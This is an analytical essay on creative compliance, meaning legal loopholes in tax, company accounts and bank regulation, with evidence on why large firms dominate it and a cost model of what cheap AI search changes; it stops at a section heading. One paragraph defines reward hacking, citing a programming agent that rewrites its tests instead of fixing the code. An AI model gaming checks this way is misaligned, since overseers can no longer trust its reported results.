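# Creative compliance and the cost of finding loopholes: why well-resourced actors dominate it and what cheap AI search changes

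## What is creative compliance, and what does it take to find a gap in a rule?

Creative compliance is the practice of arranging one's affairs to satisfy the wording of a rule while avoiding its intended effect. For example, an employer might pay bonuses in fine wine because the payroll tax covers cash and shares but not wine. The employer has found a loophole, or gap, which is a course of action that a rule's wording permits but its purpose does not. Most of the well-known cases come from tax law, but others come from company accounts, bank regulation and bankruptcy.

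The term "creative compliance" comes from socio-legal research, which studies what people do with law as well as what the law is. *Accountability and the Regulation of the Large Law Firm Lawyer* (Loughrey, 2014) credits the term to Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who introduced it in 1991, and applies it to the lawyers who worked for banks before the financial crisis. Regulators required banks to hold enough capital to absorb unexpected losses. The lawyers helped design financial products that met those requirements on paper while the banks took on more risk, and when the losses came, many banks could not absorb them.

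Researchers find creative compliance mostly among firms and wealthy people, who can pay experts to search the rules for gaps. AI systems can now read rules and suggest ways around them cheaply. The difference this makes depends on what work the experts were paid to do.

### Four responses to a rule

*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes four ways people respond to a tax bill. They can pay willingly (committed compliance) or grudgingly (capitulative compliance). They can invent expenses or carry undeclared cash out of the country (non-compliance). Or, if they have the resources, they can use creative compliance, in which lawyers rework the legal form of their activities until they can claim to fall outside a rule that costs them money or inside one that saves it.

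People usually distinguish tax evasion from tax avoidance. Evasion breaks the law, usually by concealment. Avoidance reduces a legal burden by means that the taxpayer claims are lawful. McBarnet points out that nobody can say whether a device is legal until a court has ruled on it, and that many devices succeed because the authorities never contest them.

McBarnet's later definition of creative compliance, which Loughrey quotes, includes defeating the spirit of the law "with impunity". Even a taxpayer who loses an avoidance case usually escapes the penalties and stigma of fraud, because they argued from the law instead of ignoring it. For example, UBS and Deutsche Bank gave bankers their bonuses as shares in specially created companies, hoping to escape income tax and social-security contributions, but lost in the UK Supreme Court. In *Wealthy bankers' bonuses speculative scheme denied in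 court*, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, put the tax at stake at around £135 million and called the arrangement avoidance.

The boundary is sometimes less clear. McBarnet describes a group of Australian barristers who went bankrupt owing millions of dollars in tax, with the tax office as their only creditor. Not paying was plain non-compliance, but bankruptcy law then shielded them from tax law's sanctions. Critics suspected that the money had stayed in their families, where the barristers could still enjoy it.

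### Gaps, exemptions and definitions

McBarnet identifies three features of law that people use for creative compliance. Where the law has a gap, they can argue, "where does it say I can't do that?" Where it has an exemption, they can reshape what they do to fit it. Where it sets a precise definition or threshold, they can arrange their activities to fall just inside or just outside it.

Some British universities found a gap when the government proposed to charge value added tax (VAT) on domestic fuel. They sold the boilers in their student residences to a separate company but left them in the basement. The company bought the fuel and paid the VAT, which it could reclaim as a commercial enterprise. It then sold hot water to the university, and because water carried no VAT, neither the company nor the university bore the tax.

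The wine bonuses began with an exemption from National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax that UK employers pay on their employees' earnings to fund social security. Shares were exempt, so financial firms began paying part of their salaries as large bonuses in shares, which staff could turn into cash at once. The government responded with a series of patches, or amendments that close known loopholes. A minister listed them in Hansard (1997), the record of Parliament. In 1991 contributions became payable on most shares, though not on shares in the employer's own company. In 1993 the charge spread to commodities, such as gold, that a holder could sell on a recognised investment exchange or the London bullion market.

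Employers then moved to fine wine because it isn't traded on a recognised exchange. According to The Independent, the employee received the goods along with a contract for their sale, and the proceeds went into his or her bank account. The employer saved its normal contribution of 10.2 per cent, and the estimated loss to the Exchequer from wine and jewels together was £50 million a year. The scheme worked only if the firm could acquire the goods without paying duty, so the 1994 patch covered gemstones and alcohol on which no UK duty had been paid. A 1995 patch covered any asset for which trading arrangements existed, and the exemption for a company's own shares ended in December 1996. HMRC's *PAYE avoidance*, a history of the parallel contest over income tax, also lists platinum sponge and oriental carpets among the assets employers tried.

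### The orphan subsidiary

McBarnet's fullest example of working on a definition comes from company accounts. British law required a parent company to publish accounts that included its subsidiaries' profits, losses, assets and debts, so that investors and lenders could see everything it controlled. In the 1980s many well-known companies wanted to control a business without showing its debts. They needed a company that they ran but that was not legally their subsidiary, which the trade called an orphan subsidiary.

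Under section 736 of the *Companies Act 1985*, company B was a subsidiary of company A "if (but only if)" it met one of two tests or was a subsidiary of another of A's subsidiaries. The first test was that A held more than half the nominal value of B's equity share capital. The second was that A was a member of B and controlled the composition of its board, meaning that A could appoint or remove the holders of a majority of the directorships without anyone else's consent.

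One of the simplest ways round both tests went like this:

1. B issues two classes of share, ordinary and preference, in equal amounts. A takes the ordinary shares and A's bank takes the preference shares. A now holds exactly half of the capital, and the test requires more than half.
2. A and the bank each appoint half of the directors. With a board of four, A appoints two, which is not a majority of the directorships.
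3. Each director whom A appoints has two votes at board meetings, and each of the bank's directors has one. A's side has four votes and the bank's has two, so A wins every time.

The third step worked because the test in section 736 was based on the number of directorships, not votes. A could use money B borrowed, for example to fund a risky acquisition, without any of the debt appearing in A's group accounts. This inflated the share price and any pay tied to performance, and left A free to borrow more.

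This was harder than McBarnet's summary suggests. Elsewhere, the *Companies Act 1985* defined equity share capital to exclude shares that carry only a fixed return, as ordinary preference shares do. If the bank had held ordinary preference shares, A would have owned all of the equity share capital and B would have been its subsidiary. So the bank's shares presumably carried some right to a further part of the profits or the surplus. Section 736 also treated shares held by A's nominee as A's own, so the bank had to hold its shares on its own account. The designer had to read at least three provisions together and find an arrangement that satisfied all of them.

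McBarnet reports that companies could also argue that the law required them to leave orphan subsidiaries out of their group accounts. In 1981 the authorities had successfully prosecuted the directors of Argyll, a food company, for including in its group accounts a company it had not yet fully acquired. The directors had argued that they already controlled it in substance. After the case, the Department of Trade stated that companies must stick to the statutory definitions.

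Parliament revised the definition in the Companies Act 1989 to close the gap. The Act's part on *Other amendments of Company Law* replaced the test of equity capital with one of voting rights. McBarnet also describes a broader test of actual control introduced alongside it. Companies responded to the broader test with fifty-fifty joint ventures, which neither parent could be said to control.

### What the work costs

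The orphan subsidiary example shows the finished design but little of the work behind it. That work is better documented in the internal papers of the Canadian branch of KPMG, the accounting firm, on a scheme it sold to wealthy clients. The papers became public after a parliamentary hearing, and Cornut St-Pierre used them to reconstruct the work in *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers* (2019).

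In 1999 the Canadian government proposed to tax the foreign trusts in which some rich Canadians kept their money. KPMG's staff saw that the draft rules applied only to trusts. They also read and annotated three articles from offshore-finance journals about the guarantee company, an obscure type of company that still existed in the Isle of Man and a few other places. Then they combined provisions from two countries. A Manx guarantee company could make gifts to "eligible persons" named in its papers, and under Canadian law a gift was not taxable income and did not have to be reported. The client would give a fortune to the company, and the company would make gifts back to the client and the client's family. This arrangement did the job of a trust, but the draft rules didn't apply because it was legally a company. The search cost is the money, time and expertise that go into finding an arrangement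 like this.

An idea of this kind is only a candidate until someone establishes that it would stand up if challenged. Verification cost is what it takes to establish this, and much of the KPMG file records that work. The firm obtained an opinion from Manx lawyers on the company's status in Manx law, wrote a series of memos on Canadian tax, and drew up guidelines to keep the company from counting as a Canadian resident (its directors must never meet in Canada). It also asked a Canadian law firm for a second opinion. An internal committee tested the scheme against Canada's general anti-avoidance rule, a type of law that lets the authorities disregard arrangements made to obtain a tax advantage the law did not intend. The committee approved the scheme for sale but told partners to be "very cautious", because it might suit few clients' circumstances.

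Some of what KPMG's clients paid for a lawyer's opinion bought protection from penalties and had little to do with finding out whether a tax scheme worked. *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined four other KPMG schemes. It explains that an opinion letter advises the client whether a scheme is lawful and how likely it is to survive in court. But KPMG's staff were also instructed to tell buyers that the letters would protect them from certain penalties if the scheme failed. For one product, KPMG and an outside law firm had exchanged drafts of two supposedly independent letters, and whole paragraphs were nearly identical.

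Set-up cost is whatever is needed to carry out the plan. The Isle of Man scheme needed two Manx companies as shareholders and a trusted person outside Canada as a further member. The orphan subsidiary needed a bank willing to take half the shares. One of the four American schemes needed banks to lend tens of millions of dollars to shell companies. The Senate investigators concluded that none of the four could have gone ahead without willing banks, law firms, investment advisers or charities.

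The last cost is defending the plan, which includes legal fees, back taxes and sometimes penalties, and can arise years later. The Canadian tax authority eventually decided that the Isle of Man structure was a sham, but the courts had still not settled the matter when Cornut St-Pierre wrote, two decades after KPMG designed the structure. Promoters (firms that design a scheme and sell it to many clients) price this risk in advance. One senior KPMG official, considering a doubtful product, asked whether the firm was "being paid enough to offset the risks of potential litigation".

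According to a KPMG email, the firm's fees on an average sale of one American scheme were $360,000. That is what the client paid, not what the scheme cost KPMG, and it covers both the search and everything that came after. The Isle of Man papers are only one case, but they suggest that the search could be the smaller part of the cost. Journals that anyone in the trade could buy had already described the corporate form, while the opinions, memos and reviews took KPMG another year or more.

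### Attitude, know-how and the form of the law

McBarnet attributes creative compliance to two conditions. The first is the nature of law. Legislators compromise and cannot foresee every case, and words can be read in more than one way. The second is the attitude that law is "a material to be worked on" rather than a policy with some authority. Loose drafting leads to creative compliance only when someone wants a way around the rule and does the legal work to find one.

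That work takes resources, which McBarnet describes as "money and/or know-how". Know-how can be enough on its own. People usually have to pay for it, but the bankrupt barristers already had it and could do the work themselves. If know-how becomes cheap for everyone, the rich will keep an advantage only in the other things money buys, such as a signed opinion, a cooperative bank and years of litigation.

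Creative compliance also depends on whether the law is written as a rule or a standard. A rule fixes in advance what is allowed, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour or a threshold of "more than half" of the equity capital. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves the decision to later judgment. McBarnet found that creative compliance does particularly well under precise rules, because the words can serve as a recipe, even though regulators often worry that people will exploit vague law. Someone with the text of a rule can work out at a desk what it allows. With a standard, a clever reading is still easy to come up with, but nobody can be sure it holds until a judge rules on it, so more of the effort goes into verification.

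The computer-security specialist Bruce Schneier groups tax loopholes with software flaws. His *New Book* (2022) defines a hack as something that a system permits but its designers neither expected nor wanted. AI is relevant here in two ways, and a few terms help distinguish them. A language model is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and follows written instructions. An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. Developers train many of these systems partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the score's designer did not intend. For instance, a programming agent whose score depends on passing a set of tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the faulty program.

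A person who asks a language model for a way round a tax rule already has the attitude McBarnet describes, and the model supplies the know-how. An agent that finds a loophole while pursuing another goal is a different case, because perhaps nobody involved wanted to get round the rule.

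## Is creative compliance really concentrated among the well resourced?

The claim that mostly firms and wealthy people practise creative compliance began with interviews. McBarnet studied tax avoidance in Britain and Australia and, with Christopher Whelan, creative accounting, which applies the same methods to a company's published accounts. Each project used in-depth interviews with lawyers, accountants, regulators and, where relevant, business people. McBarnet concluded that creative compliance was pervasive among "leading lights in the social and corporate world", and that household-name companies routinely used devices such as the orphan subsidiary.

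Interviews are useful for learning how a scheme works and how its designers justify it, since little of this reaches the public record. But they don't reliably show who practises creative compliance most, because a researcher who interviews the advisers and regulators of large companies will hear about large companies, and those answers can't establish that small businesses do less of it.

Cornut St-Pierre's study of elite tax lawyers uses documents instead, but has a similar limit. It covers a single KPMG scheme, and she describes the article as mainly theoretical. She argues that people have uneven access to legal technique, which elite lawyers treat as private know-how. That would explain a concentration of creative compliance among their clients, but one scheme can't show how large it is.

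In January 2013, British MPs questioned Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC, which supply this know-how. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance* (2013), the four firms employed nearly 9,000 people on tax work in the UK and earned £2 billion a year from it. They had 250 specialists in transfer pricing, the setting of prices for sales between companies in the same group, compared with 65 at HMRC. The firms said they no longer sold the very aggressive schemes of ten years earlier. The committee thought they had moved to other kinds of avoidance, and pointed out that their guidelines still allowed them to sell a scheme with a 50 per cent chance of surviving in court.

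These figures count staff and fees, and much tax advice doesn't involve loopholes. In Tax Journal's *We are winning anti-avoidance battles, says HMRC* (2013), Jim Harra, HMRC's director general for business tax, also said the facts contradicted the committee's view that HMRC was losing. But the inquiry does establish who the customers were, and the committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, described them as companies and wealthy individuals.

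### Large and small multinationals

A proper comparison needs data on firms of different sizes, which tax returns provide. Most of this research concerns profit shifting, in which a multinational company artificially moves taxable profits from the country where it earned them to a tax haven. *Big and 'unprofitable'* (Wier and Reynolds, 2018) uses the tax returns of all foreign-owned firms in South Africa from 2010 to 2014. There were a little over 2,000 of these firms, and about a fifth had a parent company in a tax haven.

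Wier and Reynolds compared firms that ought to be about equally profitable. They related each firm's taxable profit to its fixed assets, its wage bill and the location of its parent, while allowing for differences between industries and years:

$\log(\text{profit}) = \beta_1 \log(\text{assets}) + \beta_2 \log(\text{wages}) + \beta_3\,(\text{parent in haven}) + \text{industry-year effect} + \text{error}$

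If no firm shifted profits, the parent's location should not affect reported profit, and $\beta_3$ should be about zero. A negative value means haven-owned firms report less profit than other foreign-owned firms with similar assets and wages.

On average, the haven-owned firms reported 34 per cent less. Wier and Reynolds then repeated the comparison within ten groups of firms, sorted by wage bill. They found no significant difference in the smaller half of firms. In the largest tenth, haven-owned firms reported 78 per cent less, and this tenth accounted for 98 per cent of the total estimated tax loss. SA-TIED's *New research on profit shifting and corporate tax avoidance* (2018), a press release from the programme behind the study, put that loss at about 7 billion rand a year, or 4 per cent of corporate tax receipts.

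The pattern is visible even without the regression. Among the largest 2 per cent of firms, haven-owned firms had slightly higher wage bills and turnover than the others and 22 per cent more fixed assets, but their taxable profits were 72 per cent lower.

Most of the concentration behind the 98 per cent figure, though, comes from large firms having most of the profits. The largest tenth of firms earned about 80 per cent of the income that foreign-owned firms reported. If every firm had shifted the same share of its profits, the largest tenth would still have done roughly 80 per cent of the shifting, and more once we add the hidden profits back to their income. The contrast between 78 per cent at the top and no detectable effect in the bottom half is better evidence that large firms behave differently.

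"Small" here also means small among the subsidiaries of foreign companies. The study leaves out nearly all of South Africa's 1.2 million corporations because they have no foreign parent. Wier and Reynolds note that they could see only a firm's immediate parent, so a firm that shifted profits to a sister company in a tax haven ended up in the comparison group, which would make the estimates too low. They also call for a design that better isolates cause and effect, such as following firms through a change in their tax incentives.

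Other data show the same pattern, but less steeply. Wier and Reynolds repeated the exercise on a global database of company accounts and found that the largest 5 per cent of subsidiaries responded to tax differences about one and a half times as strongly as the average subsidiary, while the smallest 35 per cent barely responded. They suspect that the database misses many small firms, which would make the pattern look weaker. The later journal version, *The Dominant Role of Large Firms in Profit Shifting* (Wier and Erasmus, 2023), again found that a few very large firms do most of the shifting. Fuest and Greil used country-by-country reports from multinationals and attribute 60 per cent of profit shifting to the largest tenth. That is still a large share, but it is far below the South African figure of 98 per cent, which therefore can't be assumed to hold everywhere.

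*Knocking on Tax Haven's Door* (Davies, Martin and colleagues, 2014) directly examined one technique. When a company sells goods to its own subsidiary in a tax haven, it can set the price too low, so that the profit appears in the haven when the subsidiary resells them. Tax authorities expect the company to charge what an unrelated buyer would pay, known as the arm's-length price. The study used rare data on both kinds of price for French exporters in 1999, with 735,064 observations from 67,312 firms. It measured how the gap between the two varied with the destination, after allowing for distance, tariffs and local incomes.

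Davies and colleagues found that multinationals charged their own affiliates in tax havens about 10 per cent less than arm's-length prices for goods. They found almost no sign of tax-motivated pricing outside the havens. When they split the multinationals by total exports, the underpricing was clear among the top quarter, but the estimate for the bottom quarter was close to zero.

Davies and colleagues put the lost revenue at about €340 million, or 1 per cent of French corporate tax revenue that year. In their data, 450 firms made 90 per cent of the exports within groups to the ten havens, and about 25 firms made almost half. These are shares of the trade, though people sometimes read them as shares of the avoidance. The revenue estimate applies the same 10 per cent markdown to every such export, so the firms that export most necessarily account for most of the estimated loss. The evidence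 about firms' behaviour comes from the split by firm size.

It is hard to say how much of this is creative compliance. The rules give companies a choice of methods for working out an arm's-length price, and a company that picks the most convenient method is keeping to the letter of the law. Another company might invent a price, which is evasion. Davies and colleagues mention both possibilities, but export records don't show which one occurred. The studies establish that large multinationals shift more of their profits than small ones do, but not how much of the shifting would survive a challenge.

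### Benefits that small firms leave unclaimed

If small firms miss tax savings that the law openly offers, they are unlikely to be good at finding loopholes. *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity* (Zwick, 2021) studied one such saving. Under American rules at the time, a company that made a loss could either deduct it from profits of the previous few years and get an immediate refund of tax it had already paid, or keep the loss and deduct it from future profits.

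Taking the refund was usually better, because money is worth more now than later. In Zwick's example, a company paying tax at 35 per cent loses $100. A refund gives it $35 today. If it has to wait two years to deduct the loss instead, the $35 tax saving is worth only $30.60 today at a discount rate of 7 per cent, and if it goes out of business first, it may get nothing.

Zwick examined 1.2 million cases between 1998 and 2011 in which a company was eligible for a refund of at least $1,000. Companies claimed the refund in only 37 per cent of them. The claim rate was 31 per cent in the smallest tenth of companies, about 46 per cent in most of the largest tenth, and 52 per cent in the top 0.1 per cent. Among companies that were eligible more than once, about half of the smallest never claimed, compared with a fifth of the very largest.

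The filing cost doesn't explain this well. Zwick estimates it at $40 to $3,000 for most small and medium-sized companies, while the median refund was about $5,700. The tax preparer did matter. Zwick followed 62,431 companies that changed preparers, which let him compare the same company's behaviour under two different preparers. Certified public accountants were 6.8 percentage points more likely than unlicensed preparers to claim the refund for a client.

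A company might hire a better accountant when it starts to take tax more seriously, so Zwick also looked at companies whose old preparer had died or moved away, and found similar effects. For the largest companies, the choice of preparer made no difference, probably because they all had good ones.

This is good evidence that small companies lack know-how and that hiring someone who has it changes what they do. It is only indirect evidence about loopholes, since Congress wanted companies to have these refunds. The difference between small and large companies is also modest. Roughly half of the very largest companies' eligible refunds went unclaimed too, even though they had in-house tax departments. Zwick suggests that other parts of the tax code sometimes made the refund less attractive to them, and that some may have wanted to avoid the audit a claim could bring.

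### Repeat players

Others argued that resources bring an advantage in law before tax researchers did. In *Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead* (1974), the American legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", who rarely deal with the courts, from "repeat players", who often do. In a lawsuit over a car accident, the person suing is a one-shotter and the insurance company is a repeat player.

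Galanter argued that repeat players have several advantages even when the rules and the judge are neutral. They can use what they learned in one case to write the next contract. They have specialists on hand and know the officials. Because they have many cases, they can risk losing some, and can settle the ones that might set a bad precedent while fighting the ones that might set a good one. By choosing cases this way and lobbying for better rules, they shift the law in their favor over time.

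Later researchers tested this by counting who wins, with mixed results. *Do the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead?* (Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues, 1987) examined a century of decisions by American state supreme courts and found that stronger parties had a small advantage. Sheehan, Mishler and Songer (1992) found little sign of an advantage from resources in the US Supreme Court, where the justices' ideology mattered more. Such counts are an imperfect test because, on Galanter's own account, repeat players settle the cases they expect to lose, so the counts leave those cases out.

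Winning in court is also a different skill from finding a gap in a rule. Galanter's point that repeat players learn from one transaction to the next carries over best, but in creative compliance the repeat player is often the adviser. A company may restructure its foreign business once in a decade, while its accountants do the same job for some client every month.

Advising the government on new tax laws is an especially valuable form of this experience. The four big accountancy firms lent staff to the government to do this, and the Public Accounts Committee found what looked like cases of staff returning to their firms and advising clients on how to use those laws to pay less tax. The firms replied that the secondments had improved the legislation, but conceded that the arrangement might look as if it favoured their larger clients.

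### Schemes that nobody sees

Most famous examples of creative compliance come from court cases, leaks and official inquiries. They are a biased sample, and could either overstate or understate how concentrated the practice is among the well resourced.

Large companies get more attention from tax authorities. ICAEW's *HMRC should consider making better use of its powers, say MPs* (2026) reports that an HMRC directorate works with around 2,000 of the UK's largest business groups. A small firm with a clever arrangement has a better chance of going unnoticed, which would make avoidance look more concentrated among large companies than it is.

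On the other hand, wealthy clients can buy schemes that are hard to see. Loughrey cites McBarnet's argument that lawyers designed some of the banks' financial products to be hard for regulators to understand. PwC's tax arrangements in Luxembourg became public only through a leak. At a parliamentary hearing (UK Parliament, *Tax avoidance*), the chair told the firm that 343 client companies had come to light and that she was sure there were more. The Public Accounts Committee's *Tax avoidance* (2015) concluded that the arrangements had all the characteristics of a mass-marketed avoidance scheme.

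Studies of tax returns largely avoid this problem because they cover every firm in a group, whether or not anyone has caught it. But they can miss whole techniques. *The instruments of profit shifting* (2026) estimates how much profit leaves France through mispriced goods, services and loans within companies. Together, these channels explain only about half of the profits that appear to be missing. It is unclear whether the rest follows the same pattern by firm size.

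Resources make creative compliance possible, but many large companies that have them seem to make little use of it. Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, reports that HMRC classes more than half of the large groups it oversees as low risk and only ten as high risk. The rating may cover more than avoidance, and a low rating might just mean that a group is good at dealing with HMRC. Still, the ratings fit the other evidence. In South Africa, ten firms accounted for half of the gap in profitability between haven-owned firms and the rest. In France, the exports in question came from about 7 per cent of multinationals.

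### Evasion and avoidance by size

Small businesses also resist tax, but often through evasion rather than legal avoidance. A builder who wants to pay less can take cash and not declare it, which doesn't require a lawyer. A multinational can't easily do that, because it has auditors, thousands of employees and public accounts. So even if avoidance is concentrated among large firms, they are not necessarily less honest or keener to escape tax than small ones. None of the studies above measured evasion by small firms alongside avoidance by large ones.

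The way cases are labelled may also exaggerate the difference. McBarnet calls one function of creative compliance "fraud insurance". Suppose a shopkeeper and a bank both claim a deduction on the same doubtful reading of a rule, but only the bank has a barrister's opinion on file. If both claims fail, the bank's looks like failed avoidance, while the shopkeeper's may look like a false return. A count of avoidance cases would then include more banks than shopkeepers, partly because banks can pay for the legal opinions that get their claims classed as avoidance.

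### Know-how without wealth

Some organisations manage creative compliance without being rich. The universities that sold their boilers to escape VAT on fuel had finance staff, and their heating bills for whole student residences were large enough to justify setting up a company. McBarnet points out that the public had protested against the tax because it would hurt the old and the poor. A pensioner could in theory have used the same trick, but forming a company to own one boiler would have cost more than it saved. The case widens the group from rich companies to organisations of a reasonable size, but most households remain outside it.

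The bankrupt Australian barristers are a better counterexample to the idea that money is what counts, because they had the know-how themselves. They may not have been unusual. McBarnet quotes an official audit of the tax office which found that people who went bankrupt owing tax were "generally well prepared for bankruptcy", and this group was wider than the barristers in the newspapers. Such preparation takes foresight and some legal knowledge, though it helps to have assets worth protecting and a family to hold them.

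Neither wealth nor professional training matters much in exploiting rail fares. British passengers often find that two tickets for the two halves of a journey cost less than one ticket for the whole. They buy both, stay in their seats and pay less than the operator meant to charge. Anyone can look up the prices and see at once whether splitting the ticket saves money. Ordinary people who do this are practising creative compliance by the definition used here, though on a much smaller scale than a company with a Luxembourg subsidiary.

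So the claim holds up best in a narrower form, which is that large firms and their advisers dominate when a gap takes specialist knowledge to find and some organisation to use. They have no obvious advantage with gaps that require neither.

### Beyond tax

All the statistical evidence above comes from tax, and most of it from the taxation of multinationals. Tax suits statistical research because every company files a return and the gain from avoidance is financial. Other fields lack comparable data, so the evidence there consists of interviews, documents and individual cases.

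The best-documented examples outside tax are in company accounts and bank regulation, where McBarnet and Loughrey describe large companies and banks using lawyers to get round the rules. Small actors could hardly have appeared in these examples, because only a company with subsidiaries has a reason to hide one from its accounts, and only banks have to meet bank capital requirements. The concentration among the well-resourced is real, but it partly reflects who the rules apply to.

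A fairer test would look at rules that bind rich and poor alike, or mainly the poor, such as those on welfare benefits, tenancies and small debts. Cornut St-Pierre describes a large body of work, mostly since the 1990s, in which researchers interviewed welfare recipients, small-claims litigants and others about their experience of the law. She complains that this work neglected the rich and the technical skill of their lawyers. Studies of creative compliance, meanwhile, concentrated on large companies and their advisers. Some of the apparent difference between rich and poor may therefore exist because researchers asked them different questions.

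## How much of the concentration do search costs explain?

The loopholes that large firms dominate take knowledge to find and organisation to use. Cheap AI search should let in many smaller actors if knowledge is the main obstacle, but if organisation is, they will find loopholes that they can't use. A simple model helps to separate the two obstacles, though nobody has good measurements of its inputs.

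### A threshold model

Suppose an actor has an amount $B$ at stake, such as a year's taxable profit, and a scheme would save a share $s$ of it. The authorities might challenge the scheme, so the actor also expects to lose a share $k$, which is the chance of losing a challenge multiplied by the cost of losing. Three further costs stay the same whatever the size of $B$: $F$ for search, $V$ for verification and $I$ for set-up. The scheme pays if

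$$B > \frac{F + V + I}{s - k}$$

The figures in this example are invented. Search costs $200,000, and verification and set-up cost $100,000 each. The scheme saves 10 per cent of the amount at stake and the expected loss is 2 per cent, so the actor gains 8 cents on each dollar before fixed costs. The actor breaks even when the amount at stake is $5 million ($400,000 divided by 0.08).

| Costs that remain | Total | Threshold |
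|---|---|---|
| Search, verification and set-up | $400,000 | $5 million |
| Verification and set-up | $200,000 | $2.5 million |
| Set-up only | $100,000 | $1.25 million |

Fixed costs favour large actors because the gain from a scheme grows with the amount at stake and the costs don't. A firm with $50 million at stake gains $4 million from a scheme that costs $400,000. A firm with $4 million at stake gains only $320,000 from the same scheme, so it would lose $80,000 even if its advisers were just as good.

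If search were free, the loophole would be worth using for the second firm but not for a shop with profits of $200,000, which would gain $16,000 and still have to spend $200,000 on verification and set-up. Even if verification were free too, set-up alone would cost the shop six times what it gained. The threshold falls to zero only when search, verification and set-up are all free, as they nearly are for split rail tickets.

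The effect of free search depends on how much of the fixed cost is spent on search. Search makes up half of that cost in this example, but KPMG's papers on the Isle of Man scheme suggest that it could be the smaller part. If search accounted for only $50,000 of the same $400,000, making it free would lower the threshold from $5 million to just under $4.4 million.

The model leaves a lot out. It assumes every actor pays for the whole search, though a promoter can spread the cost of one search over many clients. It also assumes that $s$ and $k$ are the same for everyone and that everyone who would profit goes ahead. Most rival explanations for the concentration depend on one of these assumptions being false.

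In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) use a similar argument to explain evasion by high earners in the United States. They extend a standard model of evasion so that taxpayers can pay a fixed cost to reduce their chance of detection. High earners find this worthwhile because they have more tax to save. The Internal Revenue Service also audits them more often, so they gain more from evasion that an auditor would miss.

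Random audits from 2006 to 2013 found that people at most income levels had left out 4 to 5 per cent of their income, but that the top 0.01 per cent of earners had left out less than 1 per cent. Guyton and colleagues argue that the auditors rarely detected offshore accounts or looked closely inside privately owned businesses. Adding their estimates for both raises the top 1 per cent's share of unreported income from 11 per cent to between 21 and 44 per cent. This supports the idea that large actors will pay a fixed cost that small ones won't. But the money here buys concealment, and the legal argument needed for a loophole may cost much more or much less.

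### What paid expertise buys

Lillian Mills, Merle Erickson and Edward Maydew estimated the return on tax planning in the Journal of the American Taxation Association (1998), using a confidential survey in which 365 large American corporations reported their spending on tax. On average, an additional dollar spent on planning was associated with a $4 reduction in tax. Planning also took up a smaller share of overheads in larger firms, as one would expect if much of its cost is fixed.

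The $4 figure may overstate what the expertise achieved. Firms with more opportunities to save tax have more reason to pay for planning, and the study's controls may not fully account for this. If another dollar saved four, firms should also have kept spending until the return fell. Perhaps the survey missed some costs, such as the risk of a dispute, or perhaps something other than money kept the firms from spending more. Because all the firms were large, the study doesn't show how much a small firm would save with its first dollar.

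A reform in Chile shows what can happen when firms have to pay part of the fixed cost for another reason. In 2011 Chile began adopting the transfer-pricing standards of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes international tax guidelines. Multinationals had to report all their transactions with foreign affiliates and justify the prices. The tax authority doubled its number of transfer-pricing experts, and its audits rose from 7 in 2010 to an average of 54 a year between 2012 and 2015.

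In *The Race Between Tax Enforcement and Tax Planning*, Bustos, Pomeranz and colleagues (2022) used tax and customs records to test whether the reform reduced profit shifting. They compared each multinational's payments to its own affiliates with its payments to unrelated companies in the same country. Where the foreign tax rate was one percentage point lower, payments to affiliates were about 5 per cent higher, but payments to unrelated companies hardly differed. This pattern suggests profit shifting, and it did not weaken after the reform.

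The reform did not noticeably raise revenue either. Bustos and colleagues compared multinationals with similar domestic firms, and their estimates of the effect on tax payments ranged from a fall of 0.18 per cent to a rise of 0.58 per cent. None was statistically significant.

The reform did create a lot of work for advisers. According to the heads of transfer pricing at the four big accountancy firms, the number of their specialists in Chile rose from 8 to 95 within three years. Online career profiles show a smaller rise, from 9 to 67. The number of other tax consultants did not grow similarly.

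Most clients first came to the consultants for help with the new reporting requirements. Meeting these requirements meant reorganising the company's books and learning the pricing rules. Once a company had paid for this, its consultants could find tax savings at little extra cost, and they sold tax planning as an additional service. One former consultant recalled telling clients every year, "You are losing a lot of money in this transaction," until they changed their prices. In the threshold model, the reform made companies pay part of $F$, and probably part of $V$, whether or not they wanted a scheme. A scheme therefore became profitable at a lower stake.

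Bustos and colleagues have their own model of how this could cancel out tougher enforcement. In simplified notation, the return on capital that a multinational reports in a country differs from its true return there as follows:

$$\text{reported return} - \text{true return} = \frac{\theta}{E}\,(\bar{t} - t)$$

Here $t$ is the country's tax rate, $\bar{t}$ is the average rate across the countries where the group operates, $E$ is the strength of enforcement and $\theta$ is the adviser's skill at structuring transactions to avoid detection. The group reports too much profit where tax is low and too little where it is high. If enforcement doubles but the new paperwork also leads the group to hire an adviser who is twice as skilled, the group shifts as much profit as before.

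The evidence that this happened in Chile comes mainly from 20 interviews. The tax records don't identify which companies hired consultants, so Bustos and colleagues couldn't check whether those companies shifted more. But consultants said they often advised companies to concentrate services such as marketing in fewer countries, and after the reform the number of countries in which multinationals paid affiliates did fall, by 36 per cent. Enforcement may also have been too light to matter. Chile has about 5,500 multinationals and carried out 54 audits a year, or roughly one audit for every hundred companies, not counting many checks that auditors made without contacting the company.

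Pomeranz and Suárez Serrato (2025), in *Do Transfer Pricing Reforms Lead to a Boom in Tax Consultants?*, found that the number of transfer-pricing consultants also rose after reforms in Spain and Uruguay, though by less than in Chile. It did not change significantly in Colombia, which already had fairly strict rules and many consultants. The study doesn't measure tax, so it can't show whether the consultants' clients avoided more tax afterward.

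The American refunds that Zwick studied are better for isolating know-how, because verification and set-up cost little. Switching from a preparer whose other clients were small to one whose other clients were large raised the claim rate by 6.4 percentage points, about as much as hiring a certified accountant did. Both effects are sizeable, but most eligible companies would still go without their refund. Zwick also rejects a simple fixed cost as the explanation, because claim rates did not rise steadily with company size.

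None of these studies separates the cost of finding a scheme from the costs of checking it and carrying it out, so none measures how much of the concentration is due to search costs. They do suggest that know-how matters, and that its effect is easiest to see when the other costs are low. For elaborate schemes, other advantages of size could matter more.

### Affiliates and counterparties

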